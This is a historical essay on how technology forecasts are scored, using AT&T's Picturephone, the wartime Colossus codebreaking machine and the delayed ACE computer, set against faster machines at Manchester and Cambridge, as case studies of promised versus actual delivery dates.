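# Wartime confidence in building computers and the later record of predicted transformative technologies

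## What a technology forecast claims and how it can be scored

A technology forecast predicts what a machine or technique will be able to do, when it will exist, or how widely people will use it. Governments, companies and armies rely on forecasts to decide which research to fund. Some forecasts concern transformative technologies, which people expect to change the economy or society as much as electricity or the steam engine did.

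During the Second World War, engineers in Britain and the United States built electronic machines for codebreaking, radar and calculation within a few years, sometimes against expert advice. Some of them came out of the war unusually confident, expecting much larger machines, even thinking ones, to follow quickly. Their record, like that of later forecasts about machine translation, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, is evidence of how often capable engineers have been right when they said a great machine was near.

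Any answer depends on what exactly the engineers claimed, since "the machine is coming" can mean quite different things:

- A *feasibility forecast* is a claim that engineers can build the thing at all.
- A *delivery forecast* is a claim that a working example will exist by a stated date or at a stated cost.
- An *adoption forecast* is a claim about how widely people will use a technology, and with what effect.

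People often confuse these claims because success with the first looks like stronger evidence for the others than it is. The American telephone company AT&T found this out with its Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen.

### The Picturephone

AT&T was right about the Picturephone's feasibility. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* recounts that Bell Labs, the company's research arm, had a prototype by the late 1950s and showed the device at the New York World's Fair in 1964. AT&T also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington that year. Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* reproduces the company's claim to have brought an acceptable picture "within the range of economic feasibility". A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, and demand was limited.

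AT&T met about half of its later delivery forecast. In February 1969, the company began a six-month trial with forty sets in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer. It then announced a limited commercial service for mid-1970, in and between Pittsburgh and Manhattan, according to the Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History February 3rd 1969*. Knight (2020), in *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago*, records that the subscription service opened on 1 July 1970, the day after a ceremonial first call. But subscribers could not make the long-distance calls AT&T had promised.

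The adoption forecast failed. Company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch there were 33 Picturephones in Pittsburgh, and in 1973 AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide. The company had some reason for its confidence, because Bell Labs' technical achievements had until then always become successful products, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*.

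A technology can prove feasible and still fail on delivery and adoption, because the three claims rest on different evidence. A working prototype shows that the technology is feasible. Delivery also takes money, staff and, for AT&T's Picturephone, a new network, since each set needed three pairs of wires instead of the usual one, plus an amplifier every mile. Adoption depends on what customers want, and a prototype gives almost no information about that. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll drew on his own market research at AT&T and judged the technology an impressive success. He thought the Picturephone failed mainly because a picture added little to a telephone call, and may have made it worse for some users, with engineering and cost playing little part.

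That verdict has held up only in part. Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll overstated the failure, and they expected routine social calls to become the main use at home. Knight names Apple's iPhone 4, in 2010, as one of the first successful large-scale rollouts of video calling, and by 2020 millions of people made video calls every day. Yet an Invention & Technology article from some time after 2000 still called the Picturephone "an elaborate solution in search of a problem". Forecasts of failure need scoring too, and the result can depend on the year they are scored.

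### Horizon, delay ratio and the 30% rule

The *forecast horizon* is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it names. The *delay ratio* is the number of years the event took, counted from when the forecast was made, divided by the forecast horizon. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 2 means the event took twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means it came early.

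Around 1970, AT&T forecast a million Picturephone sets by 1980. If the smartphones of 2010 count as the arrival, it took forty years instead of ten, a delay ratio of 4. If only Picturephones count, the million was never reached and the ratio can't be computed. For events that may still happen, the minimum ratio rises every year. A forecast made in 1960 for 1980, and still unfulfilled in 2026, has a delay ratio of at least 3.3.

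A ratio needs a cutoff to separate successful forecasts from failed ones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counts a forecast as successful if the event falls within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1960 for 1980 has a horizon of twenty years, 30% of which is six, so the event must occur between 1974 and 1986.

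| Event arrives | Years taken | Delay ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 12 | 0.6 | Fails (too early) |
| 1974 | 14 | 0.7 | Passes |
| 1980 | 20 | 1.0 | Passes |
| 1986 | 26 | 1.3 | Passes |
| 1988 | 28 | 1.4 | Fails (too late) |

A forecast passes when its delay ratio is between 0.7 and 1.3. The margin grows with the horizon, which seems fair for distant dates but is strict for near ones. An engineer who promises a computer in eighteen months can miss the date by only a little over five months.

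Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a follow-up by one of the 2013 co-authors, calls the 30% margin subjective and repeats the analysis with margins from zero to 100%. Mullins also calculates how often a blind guess would pass, assuming that every event happens within a 59-year span and is equally likely in each year. The twenty-year forecast above has a window of thirteen calendar years, 1974 to 1986 inclusive, so a guess has a 13/59 chance of passing, or 22%. Averaged over horizons from one to 36 years, the chance is 21% with the 30% margin, 8% with a 10% margin and 60% with a 100% margin.

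So a success rate means little without its margin. Even the 21% is an unreliable baseline, because inventions are not equally likely in every year and some never arrive. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the American grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, does not find this kind of baseline convincing.

Kott and Perconti, two US Army researchers, use a different test in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They count a forecast for 2020 as true if, by that year, someone anywhere in the developed world has built the system and qualified it in trials, offers it for sale, or operates it even experimentally. They also give partial credit. A technology that arrives early therefore passes their test but might fail the one used by Fye and colleagues. Kott and Perconti don't require wide use because,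 they argue, armies often field a new weapon only when they need it for a war, so adoption reflects politics as much as technology.

That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their scores measure only feasibility and delivery. Mullins makes a similar distinction with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. The difference between whether and when also matters, since Fye and colleagues found that experts best predicted whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods best predicted when.

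### Three difficulties of scoring

Vague wording is the most obvious problem in scoring forecasts. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that can only pass IQ tests would count. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

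Some forecasts are absurd if read literally. Gordon and Helmer's forecasting study from the same year, done at the American research institute RAND, included a prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins points out that the bazooka already existed by 1942, and her researchers concluded that they had probably misunderstood the forecast.

Scorers deal with vague terms by fixing their meanings in advance. In Mullins's lexicon, "soon" means one to five years, "several" means four to ten, and a "significant" change is one of more than 15%. This makes the scoring consistent, but it can't reveal what the forecaster meant. Vagueness is a particular problem in AI forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues observe in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that the most common target of these forecasts has been machine intelligence in general, for which no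 measure of progress exists.

A second difficulty is that scorers drop conditions and hedges. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that where an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed the sentence to say that it would be. Mullins's rules treat "likely", "probably" and stated odds of 60% or more as "will occur", and exclude forecasts worded with "may" or "could". Under these rules, a forecaster who gave each of a hundred events a 60% chance, and saw sixty of them happen, would be marked wrong on the other forty even though the odds were accurate.

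Retelling a forecast can distort it, just as scoring can. *The Picturephone Mod II*, from the NYU Poly Archives, quotes AT&T as writing of "perhaps one million sets" and a business that "may be" worth a billion dollars by 1980. The Early Television Museum writes that the company's executives "confidently predicted" the million. The museum may have had another statement in mind, but a reader who sees only its version will think AT&T more reckless than the company's own words suggest. The figures also differ between accounts. Digital Trends gives the forecast for 1975 as 50,000 sets in 25 cities, half the figure in Invention & Technology. Scoring should therefore start from the original document wherever possible.

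The third difficulty is that people forget dull forecasts more readily than striking ones. In 1958 *Popular Mechanics* predicted speakerphones, call forwarding, voice mail and burglar alarms that call the police. Two years later *Changing Times* predicted worldwide direct dialling, fax machines and hand-held portable phones. All of these arrived, but few people now remember the predictions. People do remember the video telephone, which both magazines also predicted. Anyone who judged the period's telephone forecasts by the Picturephone alone would think them far worse than they were.

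The selection can just as easily run the other way. Open Philanthropy notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few prescient examples, while those who doubt it list a few bad failures. The record of the post-war computer builders probably has the same problem, since writers are much more likely to quote a bold sentence from someone who later became famous than a cautious memorandum from someone who did not.

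The best remedy is to choose the documents first and then score every forecast in them. Mullins did this with sixteen documents, but could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Even a complete list of forecasts omits the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

### Valves, relays and stored programs

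The first forecasts to score concern computers of the 1940s, and three technical terms come up in all of them.

A *valve*, which Americans call a vacuum tube, is an airless glass bulb in which a heated electrode gives off electrons and a small voltage on a metal grid controls whether they flow. This lets it work as a switch with no moving parts, which can switch in around a millionth of a second. Valves ran hot and sometimes burned out, so anyone judging a design wanted to know how many it used.

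A *relay* is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes by moving a metal contact. Telephone exchanges used many relays, and engineers trusted them. But moving the contact takes several thousandths of a second, so a relay is roughly a thousand times slower than a valve.

A *stored-program computer* keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. On many earlier machines, a new task meant resetting switches and replugging cables, sometimes for days. A stored-program computer instead reads in new instructions much as it reads in new numbers. The design needs a memory that is both large and fast, and no working computer had one in 1945.

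## Colossus, 1943–1945: a machine built against expert doubt

Colossus was an electronic codebreaking machine that British engineers built in 1943 for Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. It had about 1,600 valves, far more than most engineers of the time believed could work reliably together. Its designer, Tommy Flowers, worked in London at the Dollis Hill research station of the Post Office, which then ran Britain's telephones. By his account, he and his colleagues thought they could build it in a year, and they did. This is one of the best cases for trusting a confident engineer over the doubters, so it matters how much Flowers knew.

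### The Tunny cipher and Tutte's method

From 1941, the German High Command sent much of its most secret traffic by teleprinter, which transmits each letter as five on-or-off signals. A cipher attachment, which the British code-named Tunny, disguised each letter by adding another letter to it. The result was "off" wherever the two letters' signals matched and "on" wherever they differed. For example, adding N to M gives T, and adding N to T gives M again, so a receiving machine with the same settings could recover the message automatically.

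The added letters came from twelve wheels with adjustable pins. Five of them, the chi wheels, moved one step with every letter. Two others controlled whether the remaining five, the psi wheels, moved or stood still. To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pin patterns and each wheel's starting position. In autumn 1942, German operators stopped revealing the starting positions at the head of each message.

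In November 1942, the mathematician William Tutte found a statistical way to recover the wheel positions, described in detail in Copeland's *Colossus*. Tutte looked at whether signals changed from one letter to the next. Because the psi wheels often stood still, the combined contribution of the first two stayed the same about 70% of the time. The corresponding signals in the German text stayed the same about 60% of the time. When both stay the same or both change, the two effects cancel, and the changes in the enciphered message match those produced by the chi wheels alone. This happens in (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 54% of places.

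A codebreaker could therefore guess a starting position for the first two chi wheels and count the matches. Over 10,000 letters, a wrong guess gives about 5,000 matches (50%) and the right one about 5,500 (55%), and chance rarely moves the count by more than about 100. The first two wheels had only 41 × 31 = 1,271 combined starting positions, compared with some 22 million for all five chi wheels, and the codebreakers could find the positions of the other three afterwards.

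Even so, 1,271 passes through a message of 10,000 letters require 12.7 million comparisons. Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician who took charge of mechanising the work, later estimated that one long message might take several hundred years by hand. That looks too high for the first two wheels, since a clerk making one comparison a second without rest would finish in about five months, though this was still too slow for messages about a coming battle to be of use.

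Newman's first machine, which began operating in June 1943, ran two loops of paper tape past photoelectric readers, one carrying the message and the other the output of the wheels. Its operators named it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. It showed that Tutte's method worked, but the tapes stretched, tore and slipped out of step. The machine sometimes gave different answers to the same problem, and a single message took several hours.

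### The proposal of February 1943

In *The Design of Colossus*, Flowers (1983) explains that early tests of Heath Robinson's tape drive went badly. Before the machine was finished, he realised that its second tape only stored data, which valve circuits could generate directly. That would leave only the message tape, which smooth pulleys could drive at high speed because it would no longer have to keep in step with a second one.

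In February 1943 Flowers proposed a machine with one to two thousand valves to Bletchley Park. People there thought it would break down too often to be useful, and some expected the war to end before it was ready. Flowers answered that the Post Office already ran thousands of valves, and that the war was unlikely to be over by February 1944.

Accounts differ on how strongly Bletchley Park resisted Colossus. Copeland, who interviewed Flowers in the 1990s, writes that Newman offered some encouragement but essentially left Flowers to do as he wished, and that Flowers went ahead on his own initiative. Flowers told him that Bletchley Park "weren't interested until they saw it". Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, found evidence of greater support in the archives. On 1 March 1943, Newman wrote that the electronic machine was "basically the right sort of approach" and welcomed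 Dollis Hill's willingness to pursue both designs. By November he was planning which messages to give Colossus when it arrived.

The documents deserve more weight than recollections from decades later, although Haigh and Priestley found no mention of Colossus in Bletchley Park's records between April and October 1943. Flowers's own article is fairly consistent with the documents. He wrote that the two-tape machine kept first priority because nobody could guarantee success with a machine that had no precedent. Experts did doubt Colossus, but Bletchley Park does not seem to have rejected it. Their doubt mainly made it the second priority.

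### What Flowers knew about valves

The case against large valve machines was that their valves would fail too often. If a valve lasts 10,000 hours on average, a machine with 1,600 of them loses one roughly every six hours. Most engineers judged average valve life from radios and radar sets, which people switch on and off. Flowers had found that valves lasted much longer if they stayed on, especially with a reduced current through their heaters.

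Flowers had tested this on a large scale. In 1934, according to Copeland, he wired together an experimental installation for controlling connections between telephone exchanges. It had three to four thousand valves, about twice as many as the first Colossus needed, and the Post Office brought the design into limited service in 1939. Flowers therefore had relevant evidence on the question that worried Bletchley Park most, while the doubters were generalising from equipment that people used differently. However, his article describes failures only as "very rare" and gives no failure rate.

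The evidence also did not prove that Colossus would work. In the telephone equipment, each line had its own three or four valves that worked independently of the rest, so a fault need not affect more than one line. Colossus needed large numbers of valves to work together, with each switching operation taking about ten microseconds. Flowers had worked on an experimental high-speed data store in 1938–39, but on nothing the size of Colossus.

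This gap mattered in the early months, when Colossus had two problems that a test of how long valves last would not have revealed. Haigh and Priestley found that many valves failed when the machine first ran at Bletchley Park, and that a report of 23 February 1944 described it as "in continual repair". The second machine had unexplained faults until the night before its deadline, when an engineer traced them to unwanted oscillations in some valves and fixed them with a few resistors.

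Flowers could also be too confident in valves. In 1943 he argued for using them in new high-speed bombes, the machines that searched for the settings of Enigma, another German cipher. He and his director, Gordon Radley, insisted that a rival design with relays would never work. That August Gordon Welchman, who oversaw the bombes, concluded that the arguments for valves were "very weak indeed", and most of Britain's high-speed bombes ended up using relays. Flowers knew from measurement how long valves lasted, but his belief that they suited a given problem was a more general conviction, and it was wrong at least once that year.

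### How the forecasts scored

Flowers later remembered the first Colossus entering service in December 1943, and an earlier article by Copeland gave the same month for its installation. But Flowers's diary, which came to light after his death, shows that the machine reached Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and did its first job on 5 February.

The later model had 2,400 valves and tested five starting positions at once. The last column below is the time each machine needed to run a 10,000-letter message 1,271 times at full speed, excluding tape gaps and setup time.

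| Machine | Valves | Characters per second | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Robinson | A couple of dozen | 2,000 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| First Colossus | About 1,600 | 5,000 | 42 minutes |
| Later Colossi | About 2,400 | 25,000 | 8.5 minutes |

Around the end of February 1944, Bletchley Park told Flowers it wanted twelve machines by 1 June. He said flatly that this was impossible, but promised to have one of the new model working by then and thought others might follow at one a month. The first was running on the morning of 1 June, five days before the Normandy landings. By the German surrender eleven months later, ten Colossi were in operation, including the original, and an eleventh was nearly ready.

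Dollis Hill's other forecasts make a useful comparison, because the same engineers were working under the same pressure.

| Delivery forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Colossus | 1 year | 1 year | 1.0 |
| First of the later model | 3 months | 3 months | 1.0 |
| Each further Colossus | 1 month | About 6 weeks | 1.4 |
| First six production Robinsons | 12 weeks | More than 22 weeks | Over 1.8 |

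Flowers wrote that the remaining Colossi arrived "as promised", but their delivery rate of one every six weeks narrowly fails the 30% rule. The production Robinsons, improved copies of Heath Robinson, fell much further behind schedule. In May 1943, Radley and Bletchley Park's deputy director had agreed on six machines within twelve weeks, but only two had arrived by November. Haigh and Priestley suggest that Flowers and Radley may have delayed the Robinsons by prioritising improvements that Colossus also needed.

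The perfect score for the first Colossus is also uncertain. The one-year estimate comes from Flowers's article, forty years later, whereas Newman noted in March 1943 that "no date was given" for completion. The start date is unclear too. Haigh and Priestley suspect that Colossus became Dollis Hill's main concern only around September 1943, which would leave about four months for detailed design and construction. They think this was possible only because the engineers had already developed the tape reader, logic circuits and counters for the Robinsons.

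In March 1943 Newman expected Colossus to handle fifty messages a day and the simpler Robinson six to eight. A year later Colossus was handling about fifteen, and each working Robinson was handling one. He had greatly overestimated the output of both machines, perhaps because the Germans had made the cipher harder in December 1943, but he had underestimated Colossus's relative advantage over the Robinson.

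### Conditions that peacetime did not offer

Colossus had one narrowly defined task. The engineers knew what the machine had to count, and Tutte had already shown that the count would reveal the answer. The codebreakers then practised the procedure on Heath Robinson while Colossus was still being built. By the time Colossus arrived, they had trained operators, statistical tables and a queue of urgent messages, so there was little need to forecast whether they would use it.

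Money and materials hardly limited the work either. In February 1943, Churchill's chief military adviser authorised "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for mechanising the attack on Tunny. Radley gave Flowers the resources of the whole laboratory. Flowers recalled that many of the staff did nothing but work, eat and sleep for months, apart from one free half-day a week.

Flowers built Colossus from valves in about a year, and nobody asked whether it would pay for itself. By 1939 he had been convinced that valves could replace every switch in a telephone exchange, but such an exchange would have cost far too much. In 1946 he found the missing idea, a way for many calls to share the same equipment by taking turns in rapid succession. By his account, nobody made practical use of it until after he had retired, in 1970.

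His colleague Allen Coombs noticed the change at once. During the war, the team had gone straight from a circuit on paper to the finished machine. When Coombs proposed doing the same after the war, without building a trial version first, his superiors refused.

### Whether Colossus was a computer

The narrow task also limits what Colossus proved. Copeland calls it the first large-scale electronic computer. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, reply that nobody called it a computer at the time, and that it performed no mathematical operation except counting. They also deny that it was programmable, because its users could choose what it counted by setting switches and plugging cables, but could not fundamentally change the sequence of operations.

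Brian Randell, the computer scientist who did most to bring Colossus to public notice, had stressed its flexibility in an earlier exchange with Haigh. He pointed out in *What does "programmable" mean?* (2015) that the codebreakers also used Colossus to work out the pin patterns of the wheels, a very different job from finding their starting positions. He suggested separating what a machine can be made to do in theory from what is practical. Flowers wrote in 1983 that Colossus had features that "may justify its being regarded as the first digital computer", but he had said in a 1977 talk that those involved thought of it as "just another processor".

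Copeland believes that engineers could quickly have adapted the machines for peacetime use, and calls their destruction a blow to science and British industry. Newman's plans from June 1945 suggest otherwise. He wanted to keep two complete machines for further investigations, and the counters and tape readers from the rest for computing research, but he saw no further use for the circuits that imitated the German wheels.

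Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, accept that Colossus was far from universal and did not store its instructions internally. For judging later forecasts, that missing memory matters more than what we call the machine. Colossus was strong evidence that engineers could make thousands of valves switch together at high speed, but almost no evidence about how soon they could build the large, fast memory that a stored-program computer needs.

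### The post-war lesson and the secret

American military leaders drew a much broader lesson from the war, that "almost any conceivable weapon could be built" given enough ingenuity, resources and time. Robert Perry described this belief in a 1979 paper on the US Air Force, which Acquisition Talk's *Do we still have faith that any conceivable weapon can be built?* quotes. The leaders' main proof was the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, and the Air Force had its own example in the B-29 bomber. Perry wrote that asking how difficult a project would be was seen as a lack of faith. People did ask about cost, but the usual answer was that the weapon would be worth any price.

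As a forecast, this is hard to disprove and therefore not very useful. It claims only feasibility, and because it doesn't specify how much investment is enough, its believers can blame any failure on spending too little. It also generalises from the projects that worked. Bletchley Park had others that did not, such as an electronic unit for the faster bombes. Its designer promised it for the end of May 1942, but it arrived late and the Dollis Hill engineers judged it unworkable. According to Haigh and Priestley, several other wartime codebreaking projects also combined fast electronics with stored messages, and Colossus was by far the most useful of them, though not the most ambitious.

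Colossus could have done little to spread this confidence, because the British government kept it secret. After the war, the mathematician John von Neumann and others described ENIAC as the first electronic computing machine, although this American machine began work about two years after Colossus. In 1975 the government released some captioned photographs. Ward (2013), in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, describes the first official information as a single page and a few pictures. Randell gave computer pioneers a fuller account in 1976, but the detailed wartime report on the attack on Tunny remained classified until 2000.

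For thirty years, any public record of electronic forecasts would have omitted one of the best. It would also have omitted the Robinsons' late delivery and the bombe unit's failure, so it is unclear whether secrecy made the engineers of the period look better or worse than they were. Secrecy certainly hid the reasons for some people's confidence. In February 1946 Newman told von Neumann, without naming Colossus, that he had become very interested in "electronic devices of this kind" over the previous two or three years. By then he and Alan Turing, the Bletchley Park mathematician who had described a universal computing machine in 1936, were both planning computers. They could not tell the people they had to persuade that they had seen more than a thousand valves working together.

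## The ACE and its rivals, 1943–1958: promised and actual dates of the first computers

In October 1945, Alan Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research centre at Teddington, to design a computer. By the end of the year he had finished "Proposed Electronic Calculator", a 48-page report on a machine that the laboratory named the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. In April 1946 the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, told his superiors in government that he hoped to complete the machine in three years, but it took more than twelve. Groups at Manchester and Cambridge, which had set easier targets, had stored-program computers running by 1948 and 1949 respectively.

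### Turing's design and its price

Turing already had a design to work from in John von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, a stored-program computer that a group at the University of Pennsylvania planned to build. John Womersley, who ran the laboratory's new Mathematics Division, had shown him the report. Turing's own report went much further. Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, list 21 important ideas in it and find only five of them in von Neumann's. Turing also supplied circuit diagrams, sample programs and a cost estimate.

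The ACE would run at a million pulses a second and multiply two ten-figure numbers in half a millisecond. It had only eleven kinds of instruction, because Turing wanted programs to do what other designers did with extra circuits. This kept the number of valves down. Douglas Hartree, a physicist on the laboratory's Executive Committee, told his colleagues that the ACE needed about 2,000 valves, compared with 18,000 in the American ENIAC.

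The ambitious part was the memory. According to Communications of the ACM's *Alan Turing's Other Universal Machine*, Turing proposed 200 storage units called delay lines. Each held 1,024 binary digits, which gives 204,800 in all, or about 25 kilobytes in modern terms. Since the ACE handled digits in groups of 32, called words, it could store 6,400 numbers or instructions. ENIAC could store twenty numbers. (The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain* gives the requirement as "at least 6k bytes", which looks like the number of words.)

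Turing estimated that the whole ACE would cost £11,200. The documents that Copeland and Proudfoot reproduce show that nobody else's estimate came close.

| When | Who | Estimate for the full ACE |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | Turing | £11,200 |
| By February 1946 | Womersley, writing to Darwin | £60,000–70,000 |
| March 1946 | Discussion in the Executive Committee | Might reach £100,000 |
| April 1946 | Darwin, writing to his superiors | Over £50,000, "but probably not twice as much" |
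| May 1946 | The government's advisory council | Perhaps £100,000, including a first small machine |

The estimate had risen as much as ninefold in about five months, before anyone had built anything. Turing had estimated the cost from his own design. Womersley also used a reference class of similar machines, telling the committee that three large American calculators, including ENIAC, had each cost between £80,000 and £100,000. His class was small and his figures were second-hand, but his estimate was probably much closer than Turing's, which Communications of the ACM calls "wildly unrealistic".

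Darwin's three years is the only estimate in these documents of when the full ACE would be finished. He gave no reasons for it, described it only as a hope, and asked for high priority and full funding in return. The estimate can still fairly be scored as a prediction, because the council then planned its spending over the same three years.

### Memory as the untested part

Valves had been the doubtful part of Colossus, but Flowers already knew them well. By 1946 the main doubt about computers was their memory, with which nobody had comparable experience. Darwin wrote that it was in many ways "the most serious problem in the machine". Turing agreed, but wrote more cheerfully in his report that "if the storage problem can be solved all the rest is comparatively straightforward".

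In March 1946 Turing explained the memory problem to the Executive Committee. Teleprinter tape could hold about ten million binary digits for £1, but it might take minutes to unroll the tape and find one of them. Valve circuits could supply any digit within a microsecond, but £1 bought only one or two digits. At that price, the memory of the ACE alone would have cost between £100,000 and £200,000. The delay line was a compromise that stored about a thousand digits for a few pounds and could supply any of them within a millisecond.

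The delay line, which engineers had developed for radar, was a five-foot steel tube of mercury with a crystal at each end. The first crystal turned electrical pulses into sound, which took about a millisecond to travel through the mercury. The second turned the sound back into electricity. A circuit then amplified the pulses, restored their shape and sent them round again. A pulse stood for 1 and a gap for 0. With one digit every microsecond, a tube could keep a thousand digits circulating for as long as the power stayed on.

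Communications of the ACM describes the delay line as the only proven memory technology of 1946, but it had been proven in radar, and a computer needed far more from it. The ACE's 200 lines would have regenerated 200 million digits a second, or 720 billion an hour, and a single wrong digit could ruin a calculation. The engineers also had to make the lines work in step with switching circuits that, as Turing told the committee, nobody had yet made.

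Delay lines were also slow to deliver a particular word. Because the digits came out in a fixed order, the machine waited half a millisecond on average for the word it wanted, although the word itself took only 32 microseconds to emerge. In later versions of the design, Turing had each instruction give the location of the next, so that a programmer could place every instruction to emerge just as the machine needed it. According to an estimate in Communications of the ACM, this made the ACE about three times as fast as other computers with delay lines. It also made programming much harder. In *Whatever Happened to the Other Turing Machine?* (Carpenter and Doran, 2012), the American computer designer Gordon Bell recalls that using an ACE-type machine made him determined never to design one "so difficult and tricky to program".

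In 1946 the radar engineer Freddie Williams began to develop a rival kind of memory. He used a cathode ray tube, like the one in a television set, and stored digits as patches of electric charge on its screen. The charge faded, but Williams and his colleague Tom Kilburn realised that the machine could keep a digit indefinitely by repeatedly reading it and immediately writing it back. The machine could read any digit without waiting, since the beam could go straight to any spot. But by autumn 1946 Williams had stored only one digit.

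In the United States, von Neumann was planning a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton around another new device, the Selectron tube. By 1948 the Selectron was still far from working. His chief engineer went to Manchester that summer to look at Williams's tubes, and the Princeton machine eventually used forty of them. *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980) also links the move to stored-program machines mainly to the development of suitable storage.

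### Four attempts to build the ACE

The laboratory had a design but no engineers to build it, so Womersley went to Flowers's department at the Post Office. Gordon Radley, who ran it, promised "the highest degree of priority possible in the circumstances". But there was a large backlog of urgent work on the telephone system, and Flowers could spare only two men, Allen Coombs and William Chandler, who had both worked on Colossus. By August 1946 Darwin saw that the Post Office was "not in a position to plunge very deep".

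The Post Office was only partly to blame, because the design kept changing. Turing had reached Version V by May and Version VII by the end of the year. Coombs remembered going to the laboratory to ask what he should make and finding that last week's idea was out of date. Eventually he and Chandler refused to continue until someone gave them a fixed design. For a time the laboratory considered switching to Williams's tubes, which would have wasted most of the two men's work.

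Darwin looked for help elsewhere. He offered Williams a contract, but Williams, who had just accepted a chair at Manchester, declined. Maurice Wilkes, who was planning his own computer at Cambridge, was willing to help and had made delay lines before. Turing read Wilkes's proposals and dismissed them as typical of an American habit of "solving one's difficulties by means of much equipment rather than thought".

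The second attempt came from Harry Huskey, an American engineer who had worked on ENIAC and arrived in January 1947 for a year. He proposed that the Mathematics Division stop waiting for outsiders and build a small machine itself, the Test Assembly. He aimed first to run a very simple program using a single full-length delay line, and then to expand to about thirteen lines. Turing disliked the project and mostly ignored it. In October, Womersley and a colleague expected the Test Assembly to be ready by the end of November. Huskey had never hoped to have anything working before he left in December, though he thought his colleagues would get it working in 1948.

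After visiting several American projects in January 1947, Turing urged the laboratory to put engineers and mathematicians in the same building. Darwin did not set up an electronics group until August, and he put it in a different division from the mathematicians, under Horace Thomas, whose experience was in radio and industrial electronics. Thomas objected to the Mathematics Division building its own machine, and Darwin stopped the Test Assembly. Thomas's group then spent months learning the basic techniques. In February 1948 Thomas left to work for a soap manufacturer, and Womersley judged that the hardware was probably no further advanced than it had been eighteen months earlier.

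By then Turing was on leave in Cambridge. He resigned in May 1948 and joined Max Newman at Manchester.

The fourth attempt succeeded. Thomas's successor, Francis Colebrook, invited the mathematicians to join his engineers, and together they revived the Test Assembly under the more tactful name of Pilot Model ACE. Mathematicians soldered on a small assembly line. Early in 1949 the laboratory asked for money to bring in staff from English Electric, a manufacturing company, saying that this should make it possible to finish the machine by the end of the year. The machine ran its first program, which switched on a row of 32 lights, on 10 May 1950.

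Dating a computer from its first program makes it seem ready earlier than it was. The Pilot ACE did not run for half an hour without an error until September 1950. In October 1951 the laboratory's new director, Sir Edward Bullard, complained that most electronic computers, including his own, did not work reliably and that people had "very much over-advertised" them. The Pilot ACE went into regular service only in February 1952, and only 28% of its first 370 hours went on paid work, with the rest spent on maintenance, training and testing.

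Once it worked, the Pilot ACE was five to ten times as fast as its contemporaries, even though it had only about 800 valves and they had 3,000 or more. Its main weakness was its memory, which Swansea University puts at about 11,000 digits, or 5% of what Turing had specified.

The laboratory began work on a full ACE in autumn 1954, the year Turing died, and had it running by late 1958. At the opening, an official announced that Turing's dream had come true, but other designers had by then moved on to transistors and magnetic memory. The machine also did not quite match Turing's original plan. Communications of the ACM describes it as having all 200 delay lines, but the laboratory's guide gives a working store of 800 words of 48 digits each, or 38,400 digits, less than a fifth of Turing's figure. Slower magnetic drums provided the rest of the storage.

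### Smaller machines at Manchester and Cambridge

At Manchester, Newman had a £30,000 grant from the Royal Society and intended to copy a design that someone else was already building. Williams and Kilburn had a promising computer memory and needed a computer to test it in. Newman explained to them how a computer worked, and Kilburn set out to design the smallest true computer he could, which people later called the Baby.

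In May 1947 Jack Good, another former codebreaker, gave Kilburn a list of twelve basic operations, which he had simplified from von Neumann's plans for the Princeton machine. Kilburn cut the list to five and added an instruction to stop. The only arithmetic left was subtraction, which is enough because a machine can add *y* to *x* by subtracting *y* from zero and then subtracting the result from *x*. One cathode ray tube held the program and data, and two more handled the arithmetic and control. Users entered everything by hand, one digit at a time, and read the answer off a screen.

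The Baby, the first working stored-program computer, ran on 21 June 1948. It was almost useless as a calculator but, most importantly, it showed that the new memory could support a running program. Princeton adopted its memory tubes soon afterwards. The manufacturer Ferranti delivered a full-sized version of the Manchester machine in February 1951.

EDSAC, Wilkes's machine at Cambridge, is a closer comparison with the ACE because it also used mercury delay lines. Wilkes followed the EDVAC design and left out Turing's refinements. He reasoned that even a conventional computer would be thousands of times faster than existing methods, so users would gain more from having one soon than from waiting for a better one. EDSAC first ran in May 1949, about two and a half years after Turing dismissed Wilkes's proposals.

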